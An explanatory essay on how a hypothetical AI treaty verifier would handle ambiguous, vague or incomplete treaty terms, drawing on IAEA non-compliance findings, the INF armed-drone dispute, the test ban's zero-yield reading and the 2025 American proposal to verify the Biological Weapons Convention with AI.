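# How AI verifiers would interpret unclear treaty terms

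## What a verifier decides and what treaties leave open

Verification is how the parties to a treaty find out whether the others are complying. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes it as gathering and analysing information "to make a judgement" about compliance. At present, that judgement is made by people, such as officials of one government assessing another or delegates voting in a council. An AI verifier would take over part of it. An AI verifier is an AI system that a treaty's parties charge with judging whether conduct complies with the treaty, rather than only collecting or sorting evidence. Its decision on whether conduct violates the treaty is called a determination.

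No publicly known treaty gives an AI system the job of deciding whether a state has broken its promises, though governments and scholars have begun to suggest something like it. An AI verifier would face a problem much older than AI. Treaties contain unclear words and leave matters out, and anyone deciding whether a state broke an unclear promise must first decide what the state promised. If later cases follow those earlier decisions, the decisions may start to work as rules that no state agreed to.

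### From observation to consequence

A verifier's work has five steps. It observes an activity, establishes the facts, classifies them under a treaty term, declares whether there is a violation, and so triggers any consequences that the treaty or the other parties attach. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the United States Congress, instead lists treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Treaty language is the standard for the other four. Monitoring and analysis match the first two steps above, and resolution matches the last. Evaluation covers both classifying and declaring, which are better kept separate because a government can be privately sure that a rival has broken a rule and still decide not to say so.

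In an invented case under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (the 1996 ban on nuclear explosions, not yet in force), a satellite photographs a drilling rig at an old test site. Analysts compare several weeks of images and conclude that the state has sunk a deep shaft and run cables down it of the kind used to measure the yield of a nuclear test, but has not yet lowered a device. Under Article I, each party promises "not to carry out" a nuclear explosion, whether as a weapon test or for any other reason (reproduced in Government of Canada, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act*, 1998). More photographs would not settle whether the digging breaches this article, because the analysts could agree on everything the state has done and still disagree about what "carry out" means.

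Interpretation happens at the classifying step. The Congressional Research Service calls evaluation essentially political rather than technical, partly because the treaty language may not clearly identify which activities comply. Edward Ifft, a former American negotiator, similarly says that whether anyone can detect illegal activity is a "rather technical" question, while who decides that it is illegal is a "largely political" one. The compliance assessments that American law requires of the State Department also separate describing conduct from judging it. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of American diplomats, officials list the treaty obligations, describe the suspect conduct, and then weigh the conduct against the obligations.

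Treaty-makers often try to separate technical from political questions by giving them to different bodies. In the test-ban treaty, a Technical Secretariat processes, analyses and reports the data from a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and an Executive Council of 51 states considers any concern about non-compliance. The division is sensible, but technical work can still involve interpreting the treaty. Suppose the Secretariat's software sets aside every event below a certain size. If the engineers chose that size because the stations cannot reliably detect anything smaller, they made a technical choice, but if they chose it because a very small release of energy is not really an "explosion", they interpreted Article I. In many multilateral treaties, secretariat officials also have to decide which infringements are minor, because, according to UNIDIR, they may take up minor or "technical"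 ones directly with the state concerned, while graver matters go to the head of the organisation or to the member states.

A judgment that a state has violated a treaty may also lead to no response. In 1993 the United States showed the UN Security Council satellite images to support its charge that North Korea was violating its nuclear obligations, but according to UNIDIR, the Council did not act on the issue. Some treaties specify no consequences for a violation. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, has neither a dispute procedure nor an enforcement provision, according to the handbook's survey. The other parties then decide how to respond, and may ask for an explanation, change their own forces or leave the treaty.

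### Four kinds of openness

A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings and the text does not show which one applies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon for "peaceful purposes", and "peaceful" can mean non-military or merely non-aggressive. An army's communications mast on the Moon would break the rule under the first meaning but not the second.

A vague term, such as "nuclear explosion", has a single meaning that clearly covers some cases but leaves borderline ones unsettled. A bomb that flattens a mountain is clearly a nuclear explosion. A weapons experiment whose chain reaction releases less energy than the chemical explosive packed around it is much harder to classify, as is a laboratory shot in which lasers crush a pellet of fusion fuel. The test-ban treaty contains no definition that would settle these cases.

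A treaty has a gap when it has no provision on a matter that a case depends on. Article I does not mention preparing a test, so there appears to be a gap concerning the shaft in the invented case. But a reader who thinks another phrase in the article already covers preparations will deny that there is a gap. Lawyers can disagree about whether a treaty has a gap as easily as they can about what its text means.

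Broad terms differ from vague ones, although people often treat them as the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. This definition is broad but fairly precise, and it covers substances that nobody had invented when the drafters wrote it. However, it also covers too much, including the chlorine used in waterworks. The drafters therefore exempted chemicals intended for permitted purposes, so long as their "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. That condition is vague, because there is no sharp limit on how many tonnes of chlorine are consistent with running a waterworks.

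Gap-filling means deciding a case that the text leaves open, by supplying a meaning or rule that the text does not state. Lawyers use the term for all such cases, not only for gaps in the strict sense.

States sign texts like this partly because they cannot foresee what they will need to regulate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a general definition of chemical weapons and also lists of named chemicals. The lists govern what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The general definition already covered the Novichok nerve agents when one of them poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but they were not on the lists, and the parties' decision to add them took effect only in 2020.

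Every extra definition also gives delegations another thing to trade and another point at which the talks can fail. Agreement is already scarce. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a guide from a Vienna research centre, opens by noting that no nuclear arms control treaty now binds the two largest nuclear powers, because their last one lapsed without a successor. According to UNIDIR, negotiators tend to pick the terms that "have the best chance of attracting consensus", even where others would be more logical or more consistent with earlier treaties.

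Sometimes both sides know they disagree and decide to leave the disagreement unresolved. In the test-ban talks of 1996, some delegations wanted the preamble to mention the environment. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the French ambassador let the chairman know that she would accept a "veiled mention". In the resulting text, the parties merely note "the views expressed that this Treaty could contribute to the protection of the environment", without saying whose views these are or whether the parties share them. Thirteen non-aligned countries offered a longer version in July, too late to change anything. The stakes were low because a preamble imposes no duties, but this kind of wording works just as well in an article that imposes them.

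The reason a treaty leaves a question open matters to whoever has to apply it. A verifier that extends a rule to a substance nobody had thought of is probably doing what the parties would have wanted. But if the parties considered the question and could not agree, a verifier that settles it gives one side something it failed to win in the negotiations. The verifier often cannot tell from the text which of these happened.

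### The Vienna rules

Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, set out rules for interpreting treaties. LegaCarta's short guide to the convention, also titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes it as a codification of customary law, which binds states because they already follow it as law. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

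*Article 31 General rule of interpretation* (2017), a commentary chapter, opens with the core sentence of the rule. It requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the neighbouring sentences, the preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any instrument that some of them made at that time and the others accepted as related to it.

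Article 31 also requires the reader to take account of material from outside the original bargain. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Dörr and Schmalenbach, 2012), a standard commentary, classes this material as means "additional to the context". It includes later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, other relevant rules of international law between them, and later practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement on its meaning. On some accounts, such practice can even change a treaty. A term takes a special meaning if the parties intended one.

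Article 32 covers preparatory work (the drafts and records of the negotiation) and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. A reader may always use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Under Article 33, if a treaty has authentic versions in several languages, each has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. If Articles 31 and 32 do not resolve a difference in meaning between the versions, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

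In the case of the shaft, a reader inclined to clear the state begins with ordinary meaning. To carry out an explosion is to set one off, and nobody has done so. Article I also forbids "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in the carrying out" of an explosion, but each of these also requires an explosion. A reader inclined to condemn the state points to the same article's requirement that each party "prohibit and prevent" nuclear explosions at any place under its control. A government that drills a test shaft and wires it for measurement is hardly preventing a test. The preamble, which counts as context, treats an end to all nuclear explosions as a step towards disarmament, and a ban that applies only after an explosion serves that aim badly.

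The defender of the state can answer by citing other rules of international law, which Article 31 admits. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the duty to prevent explosions works the same way, there is no breach yet. The critic can reply that a different treaty with a different purpose proves little about this one. Suppose the negotiating records showed that delegates had discussed a ban on preparations and dropped it. A reader who finds Article I ambiguous may decide the case on that record. A reader who finds it clear may use the record only to confirm that reading, and is free to give it little weight if it does not. The two readers can therefore treat the record differently without misapplying the rules or acting in bad faith, because its force depends on how clear the text seemed beforehand,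 which is what they disagree about.

The rules permit this because they list what a reader must consider without fixing the weight of each item. Lawyers argued over the weighting before the convention existed. In Bishop's *Law of Treaties Issue of the Journal*, a 1967 special issue of the *American Journal of International Law*, the Yale lawyer Myres McDougal called the drafters' insistence on the text the "great defect, and tragedy" of their proposals. The argument continues. The textbook *Demystifying Treaty Interpretation* has separate chapters on textualism, intentionalism, and object and purpose, and a last chapter titled "Power, Persuasion, and Authority". The rules still exclude some readings, so nobody could use them to argue that the shaft is itself a nuclear explosion. But in a hard case they leave more than one defensible answer.

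The Vienna Convention's articles on interpretation also do not specify who may interpret. A treaty "shall be interpreted" in the prescribed way, whether the interpreter is a foreign ministry, a judge, an inspector or a piece of software. Whose reading binds others depends on the particular treaty. UNIDIR notes that the commissions set up under American-Russian arms treaties could have the power to agree on how to interpret a provision. Under the test-ban treaty, the conference of all the parties may consider any question within the treaty's scope. States that wanted an AI system to give binding readings could write that power into their own treaty without changing the Vienna Convention. If the treaty did not grant that power and states only asked the system whether a state was complying, it would have to interpret the treaty to classify the conduct. Its reading would then have no legal standing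 of its own, though it might still have a lot of influence.

### What part an AI system could take

An AI system could sort evidence, recommend a determination to the people who decide, or issue a determination that takes effect without a human decision. It is an AI verifier only in the last two roles.

Software already sorts data for treaty verification. The test-ban treaty's data centre in Vienna operates although the treaty is not in force, and its software picks likely events out of the station signals before human analysts review them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has worked on machine learning that helps inspectors review surveillance footage. These systems stay at the first two steps as long as nobody builds a contested reading of the treaty into how they choose what to discard.

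A system that recommends determinations would use the treaty and the case file to draft a finding for officials to accept or reject. Current language models can write such a draft, and some officials may well be asking them to, but as of October 2026 no treaty body is publicly known to have made this a formal step in its procedure. The American proposal of September 2025 to verify the biological weapons ban with an AI system did not specify which role the system would have.

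No treaty is publicly known to give legal effect to an AI system's own determination. The closest published design is *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for AI agents that states would deploy for their own purposes and that would follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent would have to classify conduct under the treaty's text, and its refusal would take effect immediately, without going through an official. But it would be judging its own next action on behalf of the state that runs it, not deciding whether another state is in breach. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the technical feasibility of such agents, and the right way for them to interpret treaties, among the open questions.

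An AI determination could have effect without leading to sanctions. The test-ban treaty lets the Executive Council ask a state to put things right within a set time, notify all the parties, or bring the matter before the conference. A future treaty could make any of these steps follow automatically from an AI determination and let the Council overturn the determination. This would be a large change because of the Council's voting rule. The Council normally decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 34 of 51, so 18 members can now block a finding against a state by withholding their votes. If the AI system's finding stood until the Council reversed it, 18 members could keep it in place the same way.

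## How existing verification bodies have handled unclear terms

Governments have argued for decades over whether a treaty term covers a particular activity, and the outcome has depended heavily on who had the power to decide. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a board of 35 states decides. Under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, the two sides had to agree or leave the matter open. The nuclear test ban is not in force, so each government applies its own reading.

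### "Non-compliance" in nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA and let it inspect. Each state's safeguards agreement with the Agency sets out the details. Under Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute, its founding treaty of 1957, inspectors report "any non-compliance" to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports it to the UN Security Council, the General Assembly and the Agency's members. The Statute does not define non-compliance or set a deadline for the report to the Security Council.

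Article XII.C refers to compliance with all the conditions of an agreement, so on a literal reading, a state that files one inventory late is in non-compliance. John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office, rejects that reading in *Defining Noncompliance*, arguing that it would fill the agendas of the Board and the Security Council with safeguards cases. He takes a narrower meaning from the purpose of the procedure. Under the Statute, non-compliance goes to the body responsible for international peace and security, so he argues that the term should cover only breaches of "actual or potential proliferation significance". In the language of the Vienna rules, he uses object and purpose to limit the ordinary meaning.

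The Board decided case by case rather than adopting either reading. It considered four states between 2003 and 2006. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, compared the four cases in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) and thought the Board's decisions were inconsistent.

| State | Director general's wording | Board's decision | Report to the Security Council |
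|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | "breaches of its obligation to comply" (November 2003) | Non-compliance (September 2005) | Yes (February 2006) |
| Libya | "in breach of its obligation to comply" (February 2004) | Non-compliance (March 2004) | Yes, "for information purposes only" |
| South Korea | Failures to report, "a matter of serious concern" (November 2004) | No finding | No |
| Egypt | Repeated failures to report, "a matter of concern" (February 2005) | No finding | No |

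The director general's report on Iran was damning, and the Board could have made a finding of non-compliance that same month. But in October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany had visited Tehran. Iran promised them that it would suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections, and they indicated that the Board should then be able to resolve the matter itself. Carlson adds that governments worried that Iran might respond to a finding by ending its cooperation or leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board took almost two years to make the finding and several more months to report it. It took less than three weeks to make a finding on Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons programme, and it commended Libya for the steps it was taking to put things right.

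South Korea itself told the Agency in 2004 that scientists at its atomic research institute had carried out undeclared laboratory experiments, including uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. The government said it had neither known of nor authorised them. The Board welcomed its cooperation and noted that the quantities were not significant. Goldschmidt thinks politics also influenced the Board, because South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's weapons and the Board had not yet made its finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse.

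Egypt's undeclared items included 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and some imported fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. It had also irradiated and dissolved small amounts of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003. Egypt said it had been unsure of its obligations. Goldschmidt thinks the Board probably took into account its decision on South Korea, made only three months earlier, although no rule required it to.

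Goldschmidt accepts that these two states differed from Iran. Neither case showed any sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment. But he argues that a state that fails to declare nuclear material over many years is in non-compliance, and that the Board should weigh such differences, along with cooperation and small quantities, only afterwards, when it chooses its response. Libya's case showed that this could work, since a formal finding brought no penalty and a month later the United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to the country. Goldschmidt also points out that some of Iran's undeclared experiments used small amounts, including 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride for testing centrifuges, and that the Board had not thought those trivial.

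Carlson calls this approach rigid. He argues that the circumstances help determine whether there is non-compliance at all, and that using judgement need not be political. He compared five factors across seven states, adding Iraq, Romania and North Korea, against which the Board had made findings in the early 1990s. All seven had produced fissile material without declaring it, so that factor cannot explain why the Board treated them differently. Obstruction of inspectors cannot explain it either, because the Board found against Romania and Libya, which had not obstructed them. The five states found in non-compliance all had or planned a nuclear programme with possible weapons-related elements, and all intended to scale up production, while neither was true of South Korea or Egypt, the two states not found in non-compliance.

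A coherent rule therefore fits the decisions. It is harder to say whether the Board was following that rule, because Carlson drew up his table after the Board had dealt with all seven cases. South Korea's case also fits a political explanation fairly well, which is that the Board spares states that matter to current diplomacy.

The lack of a definition also let Iran argue that the 2006 report to the Security Council had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replies that a breach of an obligation to comply is the same thing, and that the director general had avoided the word in Libya's case too. But the Agency's officials chose milder language for South Korea and Egypt, where they wrote only of failures to report. Arguably, they had begun to classify the cases before the Board saw them.

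Goldschmidt wanted the Board to treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the report explicitly stated otherwise. He also wanted it to reopen the South Korean and Egyptian cases and report both to the Security Council for information only. Carlson preferred guidelines. Australia had suggested some in 2004, but the Board had still not adopted any when he wrote in 2009. If states had asked an AI verifier to follow the Board's practice in 2009, it would have had seven decided cases to work from. It would also have had two theories that disagreed about two of those cases, and the Board had not said which theory it held.

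The Board made another finding against Iran on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and Iran had repeatedly failed to give a technically credible explanation. The Board held that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C. It also found, under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. Carlson had described the equivalent paragraph of the model agreement as suitable for less clear-cut cases, including those where the Agency's investigations are inconclusive. By using both provisions, the Board avoided deciding how clear-cut this case was.

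Australia's mission to the United Nations in Vienna told the Board that this was an "unequivocal" case. Goldschmidt and Carlson would probably both consider it non-compliance, since it involved undeclared material, a long pattern of failures and obstruction of the inspectors. The finding therefore does not settle how the Board should treat a cooperative state that conducted small undeclared experiments.

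The Board also did not report Iran to the Security Council straight away. It left the "timing and content" of that report for later, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the finding. A year later, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance and said it was ready to take further action. It did not vote to report Iran until 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

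### Armed drones under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Unlike the IAEA's Statute, the treaty defined its central term. The text on the US State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) page defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift" for most of its path. The ban covered ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons. Armed Predators and Reapers, American drones that came into use long afterwards, also have no pilot aboard, fly on wings under their own power and carry weapons.

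Russia concluded that heavy armed drones met the definition. Its Foreign Ministry says it has objected since 2001 to what it regards as a unilateral American decision to exclude them from the treaty. The State Department answered in a December 2017 fact sheet that the treaty's word "missile" applied to one-way systems, so drones that return and fly again were outside it. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces the fact sheet. Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official, said, "A UAV is a UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle), in remarks carried by Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 13*.

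The wording of the definition supports the Russian reading. It does not require that the vehicle be destroyed in the attack, and parties who define a term normally want the definition to replace its everyday sense. The American reading depends on keeping some of that everyday sense. Few people would call an aircraft that lands again a missile, and the definition can be read as specifying which missiles are cruise missiles rather than making every unmanned winged vehicle a missile.

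Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told TASS that there were no armed drones when the parties signed the INF Treaty in 1987. A general definition can still cover later inventions, as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But if both governments had only missiles in mind, applying the definition to drones would give Russia a ban it never bargained for.

The State Department also pointed out that Russian firms had been developing armed drones for years. But this is hard to treat as later practice showing that the parties agreed, because one of them has been protesting since 2001.

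No court or council could choose between the readings, but the parties had a standing forum for such questions, the Special Verification Commission. The United States says it answered the Russian complaint there in detail more than fifteen years before the fact sheet. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the commission met in November 2016 without progress and again in December 2017. Ryabkov says the United States refused a protocol separating armed drones from cruise missiles. Such a protocol would apparently have protected the American drones, but signing it might have looked like an admission that the treaty had covered them until then.

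More detailed drafting didn't prevent a parallel dispute over target missiles. The treaty let the parties launch otherwise banned boosters for research, including as targets for missile defence tests, under five conditions. For instance, a party could have no more than 35 launchers for them, all fixed, above ground and at declared sites. The United States said that it met the conditions. Russia replied that American interceptors often did not damage the targets, and that the launches were therefore really weapons tests. The dispute was now about the purpose of the launches, which nobody could establish by counting launchers.

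Meanwhile, each side kept its own list of the other's violations. From 2014, the State Department's compliance reports accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2017 report did not mention Russia's complaint about drones. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019 over the Russian missile, and Russia suspended its own obligations a few days later. According to the American Society of International Law, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov was still citing the drones and dated the American breach to 1999. The treaty ended that August without any decision on whether the drones violated it.

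### Zero yield and the test ban

The test-ban treaty does not define "nuclear explosion." The United States adopted a meaning in August 1995, before negotiators had finished the text, when it announced that it would seek a ban on explosions of any size. Under this zero-yield reading, an experiment counts as a nuclear explosion if it produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases.

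"Zero" still allows some nuclear energy to be released. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits can cause others to split. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each one causes. If *k* stays below 1, the reaction dies out, and *N* initial fissions lead to only *N*/(1 − *k*) fissions in total, or 10*N* when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the number grows with every generation until the material blows itself apart. Experiments that keep *k* below 1 are called "subcritical", and the United States considers them lawful even though they may release a little fission energy.

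The zero-yield reading gives the vague term "explosion" a sharp limit, but that limit does not appear in the treaty. A government could agree that the ban has no minimum yield and still say that a tiny chain reaction is not an explosion. American critics of the treaty have long argued that Russia never accepted the zero-yield reading, while supporters reply that Russian officials have publicly endorsed it.

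Until the treaty enters into force, its Executive Council cannot take up the question and no party can ask for an on-site inspection. The United States has instead measured Russian and Chinese conduct against the testing moratoria those governments declared for themselves, and it publishes its conclusions in the same compliance reports that it used in the INF dispute. In *Nuclear Testing and the Noncompliance Report* (2010), Christopher Ford, an American arms control specialist, describes how officials prepare these reports. The State Department's verification bureau writes the text, and many other offices, including the intelligence agencies, must clear it, so the result is the official position of the whole government.

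The State Department's August 2019 compliance report repeated earlier concerns about possible nuclear testing by Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. In the 2020 edition, the department accused Russia of experiments that had produced a nuclear yield, but raised only concerns about China, based on activity at the Lop Nur test site. Both governments rejected the accusations. The US State Department (2020) also said that it makes some findings of violations only in the secret versions of the report, so an accused state may be unable to answer the evidence or even see the charge.

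An outsider therefore cannot easily tell a dispute about facts from a dispute about meaning. If Russia set off a chain reaction inside a steel chamber that released as much energy as a few kilograms of explosive, the treaty's monitoring stations would probably miss it. Russia might deny the charge because no such experiment took place, or because it did not consider the experiment an explosion. An AI verifier given the same intelligence could apply the American reading consistently, but its finding would still rest on a meaning that some governments may not have accepted.

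### Who inspects and who judges

Who inspects seems to depend a lot on the number of parties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and institutions (either bodies the treaty creates or existing ones that lend their inspectors) inspected in 4.9 per cent. In multilateral treaties, institutions inspected in 47.4 per cent of cases. The figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026, so they are best read as a first look at the data. They also cover only inspection, so the IAEA counts as an institution even though its Board, which makes the findings, consists of states.

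Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for using institutions. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. The IAEA's record partly supports the second reason. In the South Korean and Egyptian cases, the governments accepted that the experiments had happened, and the argument was over how serious they were. The September 2026 statement by Russia, China and Iran was aimed at the Board's decision to report Iran. In the missile and test-ban disputes, the two sides had no neutral report to start from.

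Stronger inspections do not make up for the lack of someone to interpret the text. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification arrangements of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as the depth of inspectors' access and how automatically inspections begin. They chose the weights themselves, so small differences in the scores mean little, but the INF Treaty scored 53.74, close to the top, and the biological weapons ban only 18.82. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors spent thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking every departing truck for banned missiles. Even a longer stay could not have settled whether the Reaper, an armed drone, counted as a cruise missile under the treaty.

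Separating inspection from judgement has practical benefits. Inspectors do not have to declare a state in violation while they still need its cooperation, and a state can admit to an experiment without conceding that it broke its agreement. The governments that judge compliance can also use their discretion to bargain. In 2003 the European ministers got Iran to promise to suspend enrichment, partly because the Board had not yet acted.

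That discretion also makes the process slow and open to politics. Carlson writes that the Agency exists to give timely warning, and that a judgement on non-compliance cannot wait until a state has a nuclear weapon. Delay also gives the accused state time to argue about procedure, and decisions that depend on current diplomacy are poor guides to the next case. In the bilateral disputes, either government could announce a violation at any time without waiting for a vote, but neither had to accept the other's conclusion.

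Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automating an earlier step. They note that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a great power as its patron. In their design for a future AI treaty, unusual patterns of computing would trigger an inspection without any state having to accuse another. This would make fact-finding less political while leaving the judgement to states. An AI verifier that also issued determinations could remove much of the delay in reaching a judgement, but governments would lose the kind of delay they used for bargaining in 2003.

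## Unclear terms an AI verifier would face

Two texts give a fairly good idea of what an AI verifier would have to interpret. The Biological Weapons Convention is in force, and in 2025 the United States proposed verifying it with AI. The other is a private draft of a treaty to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The convention bans things according to their purpose and the draft relies mostly on numbers, but both leave questions that more data would not answer.

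### Purpose in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972, took effect in 1975 and had 189 parties in September 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty has no lists of named substances.

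*The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a report from Geneva by the analyst Richard Guthrie, calls the idea behind the article the "general purpose criterion". As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may hold relevant materials only for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose, so the ban can cover undiscovered pathogens. Guthrie adds that diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly, although analysts widely regard it as the key to understanding compliance.

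Suppose inspectors find a 500-litre tank of anthrax bacteria at a government laboratory. The culture may be lawful if the laboratory is making a livestock vaccine, but it is a violation if the laboratory is making a weapon. Testing the bacteria would not show which one the laboratory is making. Fluegel (2025) writes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme, because both use the same equipment and processes. He reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

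Much of this difficulty is about facts. An AI verifier could look for vaccine sales and animal trials, and check whether the number of doses matches the size of the tank. But some disputes would remain even if the state disclosed everything. Suppose its files show that it deliberately grew a more dangerous strain to find out whether its soldiers' vaccine would protect against it. "Justification" is ambiguous here. It could mean that the state sincerely wants to protect its soldiers, or that protecting them really requires the work. A reader who starts from the convention's purpose will say that a new strain is dangerous wherever it is kept, while one who stays with the text will answer that Article I expressly allows protective work. Even if they agree that the test was justified, they may disagree about how many litres it needed, because "quantities" is vague.

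An AI verifier would also have few past decisions to learn from. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board had decided seven cases by 2009, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and no council that rules on compliance. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

Other unclear terms are much easier to interpret. In 2011 and again in 2016, the parties requested information "at least biannually" on their peaceful cooperation, which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates noticed the ambiguity in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that they settled it by comparing the six official language versions. The other five all meant every two years, which was also how the parties had applied the request. An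 AI verifier could probably do this as well as a diplomat, because the parties had agreed on a meaning and left evidence of it. They may not have agreed on how much protective work is too much.

### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss verification since. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by a veteran of the convention's meetings. The White House and the State Department published no accompanying plan.

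American officials said more at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could strengthen the convention and "possibly support eventual verification measures". His examples included helping states fill in the reports they exchange each year, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, investigating outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He did not mention AI in his last paragraph, which dealt with verification itself. The Trench also reports that the officials sidestepped questions about how to prepare AI for verification and make sure that it worked. They did not explain who or what would decide whether a state had broken the convention.

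In later talks, the United States took positions on verification in general. In February 2026 it proposed that a future working group focus on verifying Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to get rid of existing stocks. In August it raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

Other governments have said little in public about the AI proposal. Russia quickly called it "brilliant", according to Fluegel, but in December 2025 it blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which then sat for only one day. Many delegations resisted the later American proposal to concentrate on Articles I and II. Some wanted verification to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation, and others pointed out that the convention contains prohibitions elsewhere. India suggested requiring any verification arrangements to treat all parties equally. *Strengthening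 the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the convention must cover the full range of threats, including those to agriculture and materiel and those that AI makes possible.

These talks take place in a consensus-based working group that the parties set up in 2022. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. By late August 2026 delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreed text included most of the passage on what future verification talks might cover, after a compromise that borrowed wording from Article I. The compromise may have been easier because the parties had already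 accepted that wording, even though it is unclear.

Agreement on each part still depends on agreement on the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without a final deal. The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the parties' annual meeting for 14 to 16 December. If the group succeeds, a review conference in 2027 is expected to set up another working group on compliance and verification. So an AI verifier for this convention would probably have no verification system to work in for some years.

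Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI should be used only as support for human judgement, "not as an automated arbiter". One reason is that states are unlikely to accept a judgement from a system whose reasoning they cannot see. Another is that few of the parties' annual reports are public. In the 2025 figures that the article cites, 113 of 189 parties submitted reports and 74 of those restricted access, which leaves public reports from 39 parties, or about a fifth. A system that relied on public data would therefore scrutinise the states that disclose the most more closely than the others.

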